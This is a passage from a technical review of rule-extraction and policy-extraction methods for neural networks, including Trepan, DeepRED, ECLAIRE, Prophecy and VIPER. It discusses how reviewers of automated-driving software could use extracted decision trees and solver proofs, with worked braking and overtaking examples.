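| Bus at a stop | Exception | No exception, since it will soon leave |
| Car at a red light | Exception | No exception, since the light will change |
| Road-marking vehicle moving at 3 km/h | No exception | Open to argument, since it may block the lane for hours |

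A car that followed this rule might cross a solid line to pass a queue at a traffic light. A reviewer can discover this in a few minutes by reading the rule, but would discover it from test results only if the test set included such a queue.

A reviewer also has reason to question the three-metre condition. If the rule measures from the centre of a vehicle 1.8 metres wide, the gap between that vehicle and the line is at least 2.1 metres, so another car of the same width could just fit through without touching the line. The rule therefore allows crossing where it is least necessary and forbids it where the obstacle blocks more of the lane. There may be a good reason, such as keeping the car from going far into the oncoming lane, but the developer would have to give it. The reviewer would also need to know which way the coordinates run, because the survey gives this condition as a subtraction,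 and reversing the axis would reverse its meaning.

A mismatch may be the fault of the network or of the extraction. The network may treat every stationary vehicle alike, or it may distinguish a bus from a broken-down lorry in a way that the extraction lost. The extraction may also have had no variable for this distinction, since a rule built from positions, speeds and line types cannot represent a bus stop. The reviewer can narrow this down by running the network on a scene with a bus at a stop. If the network outputs an exception there, it is at fault; otherwise, the rule describes the network poorly.

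### What a reviewer could do with sound rules

Schwalbe's 2023 slides require a method for obtaining evidence to be appropriate, known to work and correctly applied. The solid-line example cannot meet the second requirement because nobody extracted the rule. If engineers could extract sound rules, reviewers could use them in at least five ways, each of which depends on different conditions.

Extracted rules can be compared with the law only if their words mean what they appear to mean. In the example, "the line is solid" is the output of a lane detector. If that detector mistakes a worn dashed line for a solid one, the rule can describe the top layers perfectly and still mislead anyone who reads it as a statement about the road. The law also has to be clear enough for a comparison, but according to the survey, legal texts change and contain exceptions, conflicting rules and vague terms. Someone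 has to decide, for example, whether "foreseeable" covers a delivery van that will probably leave within ten minutes, and no extraction method can make that decision.

A reviewer can also look for conditions that should not be in the rules, such as the street lamp. Under the test in Schwalbe's dissertation, a concept is relevant to a task if it is causally related to the correct answer and changing it alone can change that answer. Adding a face above a row of parked cars puts a pedestrian in the scene, so faces are relevant. Adding a lamp does not, so a rule that depends on lamps is suspect. As with the stripes, this check works only if the extraction can express "lamp" and the network actually uses the condition. Fitting a rule to past outputs cannot establish that the network uses it.

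Finding missing cases is harder because the reviewer has to notice what the rules leave out. In their survey of methods, Schwalbe and Schels list rule extraction as a technique for finding unwritten requirements. For example, if every rule extracted from a pedestrian detector requires visible legs, the specification may have left out people standing behind parked cars. This inference is valid only if the rules cover the whole operational design domain and the reviewer knows what the network does when no rule applies. Local rules cannot support it, since a case may be missing from them only because nobody chose to explain it. The rule set also has to be short enough for a person to keep in mind.

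Rules can also guide the choice of tests. The solid-line rule has four conditions, so modified condition/decision coverage would take five tests. Its thresholds suggest boundary values, such as a vehicle 2.9 metres from the line and another at 3.1 metres. Testers could again use some of the methods that the network's opacity had ruled out, provided that they can create scenes in which only one condition changes. Inaccurate rules do less harm here than in the other uses, because the tests run on the network itself and will often expose a wrong rule. The main danger is that a wrong rule may distract testers from the conditions on which the network depends.

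Lastly, a reviewer can pass the rules to a solver, which searches for a situation in which the vehicle would violate a stated requirement, such as never colliding with another car. Beyene and Sahu tried this in 2022 for a simulated driving agent, with between 1,382 and 12,414 rules for each driving scenario. No person could review that many rules by reading them, but with a solver the rule set doesn't have to be short. The solver does need a precise requirement, a realistic model of how other road users move, and rules that match the network almost everywhere. A reader may still learn something useful from a slightly inaccurate rule, but a solver treats every rule as exact, so its proof applies to the vehicle only if the network never departs from the rules in a way that could cause a collision.

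## How rules are extracted from a trained network

Most rule extraction methods need the network's training data as well as the network itself. Researchers did much of the early work in the 1990s, mostly on small networks with one hidden layer between the inputs and the outputs. *Extracting Rules from Deep Neural Networks*, Zilke's master's thesis at the Technical University of Darmstadt, reviews this work and extends one of the methods to networks with several hidden layers.

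Rule extraction methods are usually classified by how far they look inside the network. Decompositional methods go through each layer, describe the behaviour of individual units with rules, and combine these into rules that lead from the inputs to the output. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box, run it on many inputs and fit rules to the outputs. Eclectic methods mix the two approaches. For example, MofN groups a unit's inputs by the size of their weights, but drops a group if it makes little difference to the network's output.

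An assessor who can only run the network can still use a pedagogical method, but to use a decompositional method, they need the manufacturer to provide the weights or at least the activations.

### A braking network read by both routes

Suppose a very small network decides whether a car should brake. It has three inputs, each 0 or 1. Input x₁ is 1 if the gap to the car ahead is short, x₂ is 1 if that car is slowing, and x₃ is 1 if the next lane is free. Two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, feed one output unit. A unit fires, meaning that it outputs 1, when its sum exceeds 0, and otherwise it outputs 0. The sums are:

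- for h₁: 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 3
- for h₂: x₁ − x₃ − 0.5
- for braking: h₁ + h₂ − 0.5

A decompositional method analyses the units one at a time. The sum for h₁ is 1 if both of its inputs are 1 and negative otherwise, so h₁ fires exactly when the gap is short and the lead car is slowing. The sum for h₂ is positive only if x₁ is 1 and x₃ is 0, so h₂ fires when the gap is short and the next lane is not free. Either hidden unit is enough to raise the braking sum to 0.5. Substituting these conditions into the output unit gives two rules: "brake if the gap is short and the lead car is slowing", and "brake if the gap is short and the next lane is not free". The KT method, which Fu published in 1994, automates this search for combinations of inputs that take a unit over its threshold. The search time can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

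A pedagogical method never looks at h₁ or h₂. It runs the network on all eight possible inputs:

| Gap short | Lead car slowing | Next lane free | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | Yes or no | Do not brake (four inputs) |
| Yes | No | No | Brake |
| Yes | No | Yes | Do not brake |
| Yes | Yes | No | Brake |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Brake |

A tree-learning algorithm then finds the input that best separates braking from not braking. It splits on the gap first, because the car never brakes when the gap is long. For the four input combinations with a short gap, it can split on whether the lead car is slowing and then, if that car is not slowing, on whether the next lane is free. The finished tree contains the rules "brake if the gap is short and the lead car is slowing" and "brake if the gap is short, the lead car is not slowing and the next lane is not free".

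Both routes describe the same function, although one rule from the tree has an extra condition. The condition is there because the tree handles slowing cars on another branch, but a reviewer could easily misread it as meaning that the network brakes for an occupied lane only when the lead car keeps its speed. The learner could also have split on the next lane first, which would have produced another pair of correct rules. So the wording of a rule depends partly on the extraction method, even if the rule set is exact.

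Trying every input combination works here because there are only eight. Thirty yes-or-no inputs would have more than a billion combinations, so practical pedagogical methods have to work from a sample. Most of the decompositional methods described below also work from a sample, because they fit trees to recorded activations instead of calculating with the weights, as was done in this example. Their rules are therefore approximations too.

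### Measuring a set of rules

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the rules give the same output as the network. If f(x) is the network's output for an input x, r(x) is the output of the rules, and x₁ to x_N now stand for N complete test inputs, then

fidelity = (1/N) · Σ 1[r(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)],

where the sum runs over all N inputs and 1[…] is 1 if the two outputs match and 0 if they differ. Accuracy has the same formula with the correct answer yᵢ in place of f(xᵢ).

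The difference between accuracy and fidelity matters a lot for review. Suppose experts decide that the car should brake whenever the gap is short, and the braking network makes one mistake in eight situations, when the lead car is not slowing and the next lane is free. The rule "brake if the gap is short" then has an accuracy of 100% but a fidelity of only 87.5%. The rule would lead to better driving than the network, but a reviewer who read only the rule would miss the network's mistake. Fidelity also depends on the test inputs. If the rule and the network disagree in one in a thousand recorded situations, the same rule has a fidelity of 99.9% on the recording.

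Coverage is the share of inputs to which at least one rule applies. Researchers who extract separate rules instead of a complete set often report precision and recall for each rule. Precision is the share of inputs matching the rule for which its conclusion is true, and recall is the share of inputs with that conclusion that match the rule. The rule "Brake if the gap is short and the lead car is slowing" has a precision of 100% because the network brakes on every input that matches it, and a recall of two thirds because it matches two of the three inputs on which the network brakes.

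Rule-set size is the number of rules, often reported with the average number of conditions per rule. Researchers usually assume that fewer and shorter rules are easier to understand. Zilke uses size as a measure of how easy rules are to understand, but acknowledges that critics consider it too crude.

### Learning a tree from queries

Ordinary tree learners run short of data. Every split divides the examples, so the learner chooses the lowest splits on the basis of very few. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996), avoided this problem with a pedagogical method called Trepan. Since a trained network will give an output for any input, Trepan can create as many labelled examples as it needs at any point in the tree. It works as follows:

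1. Run the network on the training examples and replace their original labels with its outputs.
2. Choose the unfinished branch where a further split could raise fidelity the most.
3. Generate random inputs that satisfy all the conditions leading to that branch, and run the network on them.
4. Find the condition that best separates the outputs, and try to extend it to an "m-of-n" condition, such as "at least two of these three statements are true".
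5. Test each new branch with more generated inputs. If the network almost always gives the same output there, end the branch.
6. Return to step 2 until no unfinished branch is left or the tree reaches a size limit.

For step 2, Trepan scores each branch by multiplying the share of inputs that reach it by the share of those inputs on which the tree and the network disagree. A branch that receives 40% of inputs and disagrees with the network on 10% of them scores 0.04, while one that receives 1% and disagrees on half scores 0.005. This suits the aim of high average fidelity, but in driving, the low-scoring branch might be the one for a child running into the road, and Trepan could reach its size limit before refining it.

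Another weakness is that step 3 can generate situations that never happen, because Trepan draws each value from the distribution of that feature in the training data, without regard to the other features except where the branch's conditions constrain them. For example, it could generate a lead car that is standing still and braking hard. Trepan would then use part of a small tree to match the network in such situations.

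Craven and Shavlik tested Trepan on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes, and recognising two kinds of DNA sequence. Fidelity, the share of test cases on which the tree agreed with the network, ranged from 85.7% to 95.9%, and the trees had nine to twelve splits on average. For DNA regions that code for proteins, C4.5, a standard tree learner, produced a tree with 155 splits when it learned directly from the data. Trepan's tree had ten and was slightly more accurate, at 91.4% against 90.3%. On the other DNA task, Trepan's tree agreed with the correct answer (87.6%) more often than with the network (85.7%), so fidelity has to be measured separately from accuracy.

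These are good results for trees that fit on one page, but the networks had at most 40 hidden units and 64 input features, and people could look up what each feature meant. Because Trepan does not require a particular network architecture, its basic idea also applies to other models, and researchers have since used queries to extract trees from driving policies.

### From one hidden layer to several

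CRED, which Sato and Tsukimoto published in 2001, is a decompositional method that extracts rules using decision trees. Zilke describes three stages. CRED first records the activations of the hidden units for the training examples and fits a tree that predicts the network's output from them. Activations usually take values other than 0 and 1, so the tree contains thresholds such as "h₂ > 0.5". For each threshold, CRED then fits another tree that predicts from the inputs whether the unit's activation is above it. Finally, it substitutes the input conditions into the rules about hidden units and simplifies the result.

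In the braking network, CRED's first tree could contain the rule "brake if h₁ does not fire and h₂ does". Unit h₁ does not fire if the gap is long, or if the gap is short and the lead car is not slowing. Unit h₂ fires only if the gap is short and the next lane is occupied. Combining these conditions gives two candidate rules. CRED deletes the one that requires the gap to be both long and short. The other is the three-condition rule that the pedagogical route also produced.

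CRED handles only one hidden layer. DeepRED, the method in Zilke's thesis, repeats CRED's procedure for each layer. It describes the output in terms of the last hidden layer, then describes each condition in that description in terms of the layer before, and so on down to the inputs. It then merges the descriptions one layer at a time, starting from the output, and deletes impossible and redundant conditions after each merge. It also stores each tree to avoid learning the same one twice.

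Merging rules across layers makes DeepRED impractical for large networks. If a rule has four conditions and the layer below has five alternative descriptions of each, there are 5⁴ = 625 ways to combine them. If each of the 625 new rules again has four conditions with five alternatives, the next layer brings the total to about 390,000. Many combinations are impossible, but the method has to generate them before it can delete them.

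DeepRED did better on several tasks than C4.5 fitted to the network's outputs, but some of the experiments ran out of memory or time. A very small network, with 784 inputs, hidden layers of ten and five units, and two outputs, yielded more than 100,000 rule terms, each a single condition. Its inputs would hold one greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, and it has about 7,900 weights if every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. The rules would then contain more than twelve terms for every weight, and a reviewer would receive more than 2,000 pages of them at 50 terms to a page.

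Before extracting the rules, Zilke also tried removing inputs that had little effect on the network's performance. This shortens the rules, but they then describe a reduced copy of the network, and someone has to show that the copy behaves like the original.

### Avoiding the multiplication of rules

Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, changed the substitution step. For each hidden layer, their method, ECLAIRE, learns rules that predict the network's final output from that layer's activations. It then checks which training examples satisfy all of a rule's conditions, and learns a tree that predicts this directly from the inputs. In the braking network, only one of the eight inputs makes h₂ fire but not h₁, so ECLAIRE could describe that input without combining separate descriptions of h₁ and h₂.

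As a result, the rule counts add up instead of multiplying. If one intermediate rule leads to five input rules and another to seven, the final set contains twelve. The researchers proved that with a suitable tree learner, the running time grows at most in proportion to dN³m, where d is the number of hidden layers, N the number of training examples and m the largest number of units in a layer. DeepRED's running time can grow exponentially.

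The drawback is that the final rules are combined by voting. Several rules may apply to the same input and disagree, in which case the input gets the class with the most votes. If no rule applies, it gets a default class. A reviewer who finds an alarming rule therefore cannot tell from that rule alone what the full set would do, because other rules may outvote it.

The following results from Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues are averages over five splits of the data. Each cell gives the fidelity, with the number of rules in brackets. The black-box baseline is C5.0, the successor to C4.5, fitted to the network's outputs on the training examples. The DeepRED column is for a version that also uses C5.0.

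| Task | Black-box baseline | DeepRED version | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial XOR problem | 53.0% (1) | 88.1% (9,150) | 91.4% (87) |
| Breast cancer, immunohistochemical subtype | 93.0% (22) | 92.3% (4,141) | 94.7% (48) |
| Breast cancer, tumour tissue type | 89.3% (13) | 89.3% (599) | 89.4% (30) |
| Particle physics, MAGIC data | 85.4% (58) | 81.0% (5,143) | 87.4% (396) |
| Particle physics, MiniBooNE data | 94.1% (151) | 86.4% (263) | 94.6% (1,485) |
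| Recognising 26 letters | 60.3% (468) | 4.1% (16,203) | 55.7% (1,219) |

ECLAIRE improves on DeepRED. On the XOR problem, it took about four seconds on a laptop, compared with more than six minutes for DeepRED. The number of rules DeepRED extracted for that problem also varied widely, with a standard deviation larger than the average. For the particle-physics tasks, the researchers had to prune DeepRED's trees heavily for it to finish within six hours.

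Reading the hidden layers gave ECLAIRE a very large advantage over the black-box baseline only on the XOR problem, where the answer is "yes" if exactly one of two inputs is above a half. Neither input is informative by itself, so a tree learner finds no good first split and stops. The network had already combined the two inputs in its hidden layers, where ECLAIRE could use the result. On the four medical and physics tasks, ECLAIRE gained at most two percentage points and needed two to ten times as many rules. On the letters it did worse than the baseline. Unlike Trepan, the baseline created no new inputs, so a stronger pedagogical method might have narrowed the gap further.

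Extracted rules can have a respectable accuracy and still explain the network poorly. In the tumour tissue data, 91.3% of the samples belong to one class, so a single rule that always named this class would be correct more often than ECLAIRE's 30 rules, whose accuracy was 88.9%. The researchers therefore prefer a measure that accounts for the imbalance, and ECLAIRE did better on it than the other methods. Driving data have a similar imbalance, because cars rarely brake hard.

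The letter-recognition results suggest that ECLAIRE works less well on networks with many possible outputs. The network recognised 95% of the letters, but ECLAIRE's rules matched its output only a little more than half the time. The researchers think that as the number of classes grows, too few examples satisfy each intermediate rule for the tree learner to work well. When they let ECLAIRE use the raw inputs as an additional layer, which makes it an eclectic method, fidelity rose to 64.7% with 1,842 rules.

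### Proving rules about activations

All of these methods aim for rules about the network's inputs. Prophecy, a tool developed by researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center and Carnegie Mellon University, instead produces rules about the activations in an inner layer. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method, and *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) turned it into an automated tool. A rule has the form "for every input x, if the activations in layer l satisfy the pattern σ, the output has the property P". The pattern might be "unit 3 is on and unit 7 is off", where "on" means the unit's output is above zero. The 2025 version also allows other thresholds.

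To find such rules, Prophecy runs a set of inputs through the network and records the activations in the chosen layer and whether each output has the property. It then fits a decision tree to these records and keeps only the paths whose training examples all have the same result. It can check these candidate rules on new data, or pass them to a solver that tries to prove them.

One such rule for the braking network is "If h₁ fires, brake." To check it, the solver would search for an input that makes h₁ fire without making the car brake. No such input exists, because the braking sum is at least 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 whenever h₁ fires, and this proves the rule for every possible input. But a reviewer cannot understand the rule without knowing that h₁ stands for a short gap and a slowing lead car.

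In practice, the proofs in the 2025 tool are narrower. The solver checks only inputs and activations between the smallest and largest values found among the training examples that match the pattern. If it finds a counterexample or runs out of time, Prophecy replaces the range of activations with the values from a single example, and if necessary fixes the input to that example as well. The last attempt always succeeds, because it only confirms what the network does on one known input. A reviewer who receives a "proved" rule therefore needs to know how large a region the proof covers.

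The 2019 case study examined ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The system is closer to a vehicle's planning software than to its camera software, because its inputs are named quantities such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. Gopinath and colleagues analysed one of the system's 45 networks, which has six hidden layers of 50 units each. Prophecy learned 25 patterns from about 384,000 inputs in four and a half minutes. One pattern in the fifth layer covered 109,417 inputs for which the network's advice was "clear of conflict". A solver proved a refined version of this pattern within five minutes.

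The team also used this pattern to speed up proofs of requirements that experts had already written. To show that all inputs in region A lead to advice B, the solver can prove that every input in A produces the pattern σ, and then that σ always leads to B. Each proof involves only part of the network. For one requirement, this reduced the time from 31 minutes to seven. The solver had run for 12 hours on another requirement without proving it. The team divided that region into many smaller cases and checked them in parallel. The covered part then took an hour, and the longest remaining job took two hours and ten minutes. Parallel jobs use more computers, so total computation fell by less than these times suggest.

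The rules were more useful to the solver than they would be to a reader. To complete the seven-minute proof, the researchers had to strengthen the pattern until it fixed 48 of the layer's 50 units as on or off. They got more readable results by translating patterns back into ranges of the original inputs. For example, at one distance and pair of angles, the speeds of the two aircraft did not affect the advice. Experts on the system confirmed that this was correct and new to them. This translation is useful because ACAS Xu has only a few inputs, all of them named quantities.

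Gopinath and colleagues (2025) had mixed results with images. In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, a rule for the digit 5 had twelve conditions and matched 78% of the correctly recognised fives in new data, with no false matches. The solver proved this rule in 15 seconds. A rule for the digit 2 matched only 18% of its cases. After 20 minutes, the solver had ruled out confusion with six of the nine other digits and had run out of time on the rest.

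The researchers also applied Prophecy to CLIP, a much larger model that links images and text, to find rules that predict when it would correctly tell cars from trucks. They had 263,168 activations for each of 497 images, so a tree learner could easily find some that separated the training images by chance. The rule for correct answers was right for every training image it matched but for only 67% of the test images it matched. The reported percentages imply that CLIP classified 100 of the 149 test images correctly, which is also 67%. On these figures, CLIP was no more likely to be right about a test image that matched the rule than about one picked at random, although the paper describes the rules as showing potential.

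### Linking activations to pedestrians and vehicles

Members of the Prophecy team have also tried to connect activation patterns with things that people can name. In feature-guided analysis, the conclusion of a rule is a label that a person gave the image, such as "pedestrian present", rather than the network's output. The rule therefore shows which internal activity accompanies pedestrians, but not what the network outputs when they are present.

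The original study applied this to YOLOv4-Tiny, an object detector for automated driving, with 4,000 labelled images. *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (Formica, Gregis and colleagues, 2025) reports that study's results alongside its own. Across eight labels, the best rules had an average precision of 74% and an average recall of 32% on test images, with 18 conditions each. The rule for "pedestrian present" needed 25 conditions. It matched 35% of the images with pedestrians, and 30% of its matches were wrong. The rule would therefore be a poor basis for claiming to know how the detector represents people. These figures do not measure how well the detector finds pedestrians, since it can represent a pedestrian in many ways that one rule does not capture.

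Formica and colleagues could not repeat the driving experiment because the original team had not released its code or the retrained detector. They wrote their own version and tested it on handwritten digits and on microscope images of lymphoma, a type of cancer. Precision averaged above 99% for both, but recall was only 60% for the digits and 46% for the lymphoma images. The higher precision may be due more to the simpler images than to the method.

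Using several rules for the same label can raise low recall. In a decision tree, each input follows one path, so rules from different paths never match the same input and their recalls add up. In the braking tree, for instance, one rule catches two of the three braking inputs and the other catches the third. Formica, Zanenga and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis*, combined the ten rules with the highest recall for each label. Compared with the single best rule, recall on test images rose by 26 percentage points for the digits and 31 for the lymphoma images, while precision fell by less than one point. They did not test this on a driving detector. The digit rules in the earlier replication had 23 conditions on average, so with ten rules of that length, a reviewer would have to read about 230 conditions on unnamed units for a single label.

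## Extracting and checking a readable driving policy

A policy is a function that chooses a driving action from a description of the current situation. The small braking network was a policy, but the examples treated each of its decisions separately. In traffic, every action changes the situation in which the vehicle chooses the next one. This makes a policy harder to copy into rules than a classifier, and researchers have developed extraction methods specifically for policies.

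### How small errors grow

A tree's steering errors affect the situations it faces next, whereas misreading one handwritten digit doesn't change the next digit. For example, engineers might train a tree on recordings of a network keeping a car in the middle of its lane. The network never strays far from the middle, so all the recorded situations are close to it. If the tree steers slightly too far to the left, the car may end up 40 cm off centre, where the tree had few examples to learn from. Its next action is then more likely to be wrong as well, and may take the car to a position for which it had no examples. Early networks that copied human steering had the same weakness.

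A decision tree can have high fidelity on the recording and still drive differently from the network. A tree with 99% fidelity disagrees with the network once in 100 decisions on average. If the disagreements are independent, a drive of 200 decisions has a 13% chance of containing none. After the first disagreement, the 99% figure may no longer apply, because the car can be in situations that the recording does not represent.

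In 2011 Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". Applied to a network and a tree, it works as follows:

1. Let the network drive in a simulator, and record each situation together with the network's action.
2. Train a tree on this recording.
3. Let the tree drive, and record the situations it reaches, including those that result from its own mistakes.
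4. Run the network on each of these situations to find out which action it would have chosen.
5. Add the new examples to the old ones and train a new tree on all of them.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for a set number of rounds, then keep the best tree.

In the lane-keeping example, step 3 produces situations in which the car is 40 cm off centre, and step 4 produces the steering that brings it back. If the simulator is realistic, DAgger's new inputs are situations that a car could reach, unlike the inputs that Trepan generates at random. But an assessor needs a simulator as well as the network, because a log of past drives does not record what would have happened after a different action.

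### Weighting situations by the cost of a mistake

DAgger treats every disagreement as equally bad, so the tree learner adds branches even where the choice of action hardly matters. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) found that this made trees much larger than necessary. Their method, VIPER, also takes into account how much worse the outcome of a wrong action would be.

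This information comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a network by trial and error, usually in a simulator, and gives it a numerical reward for good results. Many such methods also learn a function Q(s, a). This is an estimate of the total future reward if the vehicle takes action a in situation s and follows the network's policy from then on. V(s) is the same total if the network chooses the current action too. VIPER gives each situation the weight

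w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a),

which is the difference between following the network and taking the worst available action. In each round, VIPER collects examples in the same way as DAgger. It then draws a new training set from everything collected so far, choosing each example with a probability proportional to its weight, and trains an ordinary decision tree on that set.

Suppose a recording contains 1,000 situations on an empty motorway and five in which a child steps into the road. On the motorway, the best action is worth 100 points and the worst 98, so each situation has a weight of 2. With the child in the road, braking is worth 90 points and accelerating 10, so the weight is 80. The five situations with the child make up 0.5% of the recording but about 17% of the new training set. VIPER therefore prioritises the branch for these situations, which Trepan might never refine.

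The weighting has two weak points. First, it relies on the network's own estimates of how bad each action would be, so if the network did not learn in training that a situation is dangerous, VIPER will give that situation a low weight. Second, the formula uses the worst available action, however unlikely a tree is to choose it. If the available actions on the motorway included steering into the barrier, the empty road would also get a high weight, and the situation with the child would lose most of its priority.

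Bastani and colleagues use a small artificial problem to show why counting disagreements can mislead. A policy that disagrees with the expert at a single step earns nothing, while one that disagrees at almost every step earns nearly the maximum. Similarly, a car could copy the network perfectly for an hour but miss the motorway exit, while another could take a different road throughout and arrive a minute late. They also proved a better performance guarantee for a weighted version of DAgger than the known one for DAgger itself. VIPER applies the weighting idea to decision trees, but the guarantee does not cover them because the proof depends on convexity, a mathematical property that tree learning lacks.

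It worked well on the video game Pong. The tree received the positions and movements of the ball and paddle as numbers, although the network it copied played from screen images. These are the smallest trees with which each method reached a given score:

| Score in Pong (range −21 to 21) | DAgger | VIPER |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 127 nodes | 31 nodes |
| 20 | 3,459 nodes | 127 nodes |
| 21 | 7,967 nodes | 769 nodes |

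A tree of 769 nodes has 384 conditions and 385 end points, which is a lot to read for a game with three possible actions. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticises VIPER for disregarding readability and growing large trees. The criticism is fair, but readability was not a goal Bastani and colleagues had set themselves. They chose trees mainly because software can verify them efficiently. Size is a greater problem when the output is a continuous quantity, such as a force, rather than a choice between a few actions. For a simulated running robot, VIPER's tree needed 9,757 nodes and earned a reward of 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network.

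### What a solver can prove about a tree

Each path through a tree is a list of simple inequalities, such as "the ball is left of 12 and the paddle is right of 15". If the rules of motion are also linear, a solver can combine them with the tree and search for a sequence of events that ends in failure. Bastani and colleagues did this for a simplified Pong in which the opponent is a wall. Their tree had 31 nodes and played 50 games without a miss. They tried to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always gets back there within 40 steps. A proof would mean the tree never loses, since the same argument applies each time the ball returns.

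The solver found a counterexample that had not appeared in the 50 games. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. The researchers could repair the system by adding one condition at the top of the tree or by making the paddle slightly longer. With either change, the solver proved within five seconds that the tree never loses. This is a strong argument for a readable policy, because the team could see the bad decision in the tree and change it without retraining.

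They also compared how long it takes to check the robustness of a tree and a neural network, meaning how far the inputs can change before the action does. For the 769-node Pong tree, this took just under three seconds in each of five situations. Reluplex, a tool that verifies neural networks directly, took between 12 and 649 seconds in four of the situations and had not finished the fifth after an hour. The team ran Reluplex on a separate network, trained on the same seven numbers that the tree received, because the network that the tree copied worked from images.

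In another of their proofs, a solver took 1.5 seconds to show that a tree with a single condition would keep a pole balanced on a moving cart. However, the proof covers only the first ten time steps and uses a linear approximation of the cart's motion, which is accurate only while the pole is nearly vertical. A reviewer of such a proof for a vehicle would have to ask how long a period it covers and when its approximations fail.

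### Describing the network or replacing it

The fault the solver found in simplified Pong was in the tree. Bastani and colleagues mention in a footnote that the original network did not fail in that situation, although they could not tell whether it failed in others. The fault and the later proof therefore apply to the system in use only if the tree has replaced the network. If the network is still playing and the tree only describes it, the fault is a false alarm.

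The same choice arises for a vehicle. If a tree drives in place of the network, the network serves only to train it. The tree does not need to match the network closely, because nobody relies on it to describe the network, but it must drive safely and well by itself. Reviewers can then inspect the tree's conditions and measure structural coverage, and their findings apply to the software in the car.

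Laflamme, Doppler and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable reinforcement learning for powertrain control engineering*, planned a replacement of this kind for an automatic gearbox. The group, which included engineers from Bosch, trained a network to choose a gear from engine speed, vehicle speed and accelerator pedal position. They then trained a tree to imitate the network and converted the tree into a look-up table, which control engineers already use and can test directly. Their main reason was that ISO 26262 does not account for machine learning. They had first tried to learn a table without a network, but this took more data because each entry had to be learned separately, and they had to choose the step size between entries by hand. The study used a simulated vehicle, and choosing a gear from three numbers is far easier than choosing a path through traffic.

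A developer who intends to use the tree in the vehicle might also skip the network and train a tree directly, as *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2022) proposes.

A tree that only describes the network must agree with it, above all in situations where the network might do something dangerous. How well the tree itself would drive doesn't matter, because it never controls the car. VIPER is better suited to producing a tree that replaces the network, because it gives up agreement where a wrong action makes little difference. For example, a reviewer may want to know why a network keeps changing lanes for no apparent benefit. If changing lanes and staying have almost the same value, VIPER gives those situations little weight, and its tree may not reproduce the habit.

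Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, used a tree only to describe an agent's behavior. They trained the tree with DAgger, then had a language model explain a particular action from the conditions on the path that led to it. Their tasks were games and a simulated search-and-rescue mission, not driving. The agents in the tests followed programmed strategies, so the researchers could compare each explanation with the agent's aim. For instance, when an engineer agent was exploring rooms and ignoring rubble, the conditions on the path were mostly about unexplored rooms. People who read the explanations also predicted the agents' next actions more accurately.

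The method was less reliable for agents that prioritised rescue and were pursuing a short-term goal. In these tests, the language model predicted the next action correctly in 40% of 20 cases when given the tree's path, compared with 75% when given examples of the agent's past behaviour instead. Zhang and colleagues also caution that a decision tree does not explicitly represent causes, so a condition on the path may not be the reason for the action.

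### A tree for overtaking

In *Can you trust your autonomous car?* (2021), Schmidt, Kontes and colleagues at Fraunhofer IIS, a German research institute, applied policy extraction to driving. They observed that hand-written driving rules have to be very cautious to be safe, which limits their practical use. Policies learned by reinforcement learning can be more efficient but come without a formal guarantee. The researchers wanted to learn the behaviour first and then convert it into something that a solver could check.

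Their method first uses reinforcement learning to train a network with safety distances, so the network has to find efficient behaviour while keeping clear of other vehicles. An imitation method then extracts a decision tree from the network. Finally, a solver checks the tree together with a model of how the vehicles move. Fraunhofer IIS's *AI framework for autonomous systems* describes what appears to be the same method under the name SafeVIPER. The policy there has to overtake several vehicles, for example on a motorway, and find the best moment to change lanes when the car ahead may also pull out to overtake.

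For the proof, engineers write the tree, the motion of the vehicles and the definition of an accident as logical formulas. The solver then searches for values that make all the formulas true together. For example, an invented rule might allow a lane change if the car behind in the next lane is more than 20 metres away. If changing lanes takes three seconds and the model assumes that the car behind approaches at up to 10 metres per second, the solver could return a gap of 25 metres and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, since the car behind would gain 30 metres in that time. If the rule required a gap of more than 35 metres, no such values would exist and the rule would be safe within the model. The proof would not cover a car closing at 15 metres per second, which could still cause a collision.

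Schmidt and colleagues proved that their policy avoids all catastrophic events under linearized dynamics, which replace the true equations of motion with linear approximations. The accuracy of these approximations depends on the manoeuvre. A car's sideways speed is its forward speed multiplied by the sine of its angle to the lane, and a common linear approximation replaces the sine with the angle itself, in radians. At 3 degrees, which is plausible for a lane change, the error is less than 0.1%, but at 30 degrees, as in a skid, it is almost 5%. Linear models are much less accurate still when tyres lose their grip. The proof is therefore more informative about ordinary overtaking than about the moments after something has gone wrong.

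They also found that the tree was safer than the network from which they had extracted it, even though they had trained that network for safety. This is probably partly because the extraction step included three safety extensions, which Fraunhofer IIS mentions but does not name. A small tree can also lose some of a network's errors because it is small. Suppose a network brakes in 99 of 100 similar situations with a short gap and accelerates in the other one because of a quirk in its training. A tree with one branch for all short gaps will brake in all 100. The opposite can happen too, as the fault in simplified Pong shows, so nobody can assume that an extracted tree will be safer.

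The finding is encouraging for anyone who wants to use the tree to drive the car. But a tree that is safer than the network is a poor description of it, because the two must disagree in at least some of the situations where the network causes an accident. A reviewer who read the tree would see sensible braking rules and would not learn about the network's quirk.

### Rules for a simulated city car

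Beyene and Sahu left the network in place and used extracted rules to reason about it. Their 2022 experiment used CARLA, an open simulator for urban driving. As they describe it, the driving network receives the image from a front-facing camera and predicts waypoints, the positions where the car should go next. It is a 476-megabyte convolutional network, a type common in image processing. A conventional controller turns the waypoints into steering, throttle and brake commands.

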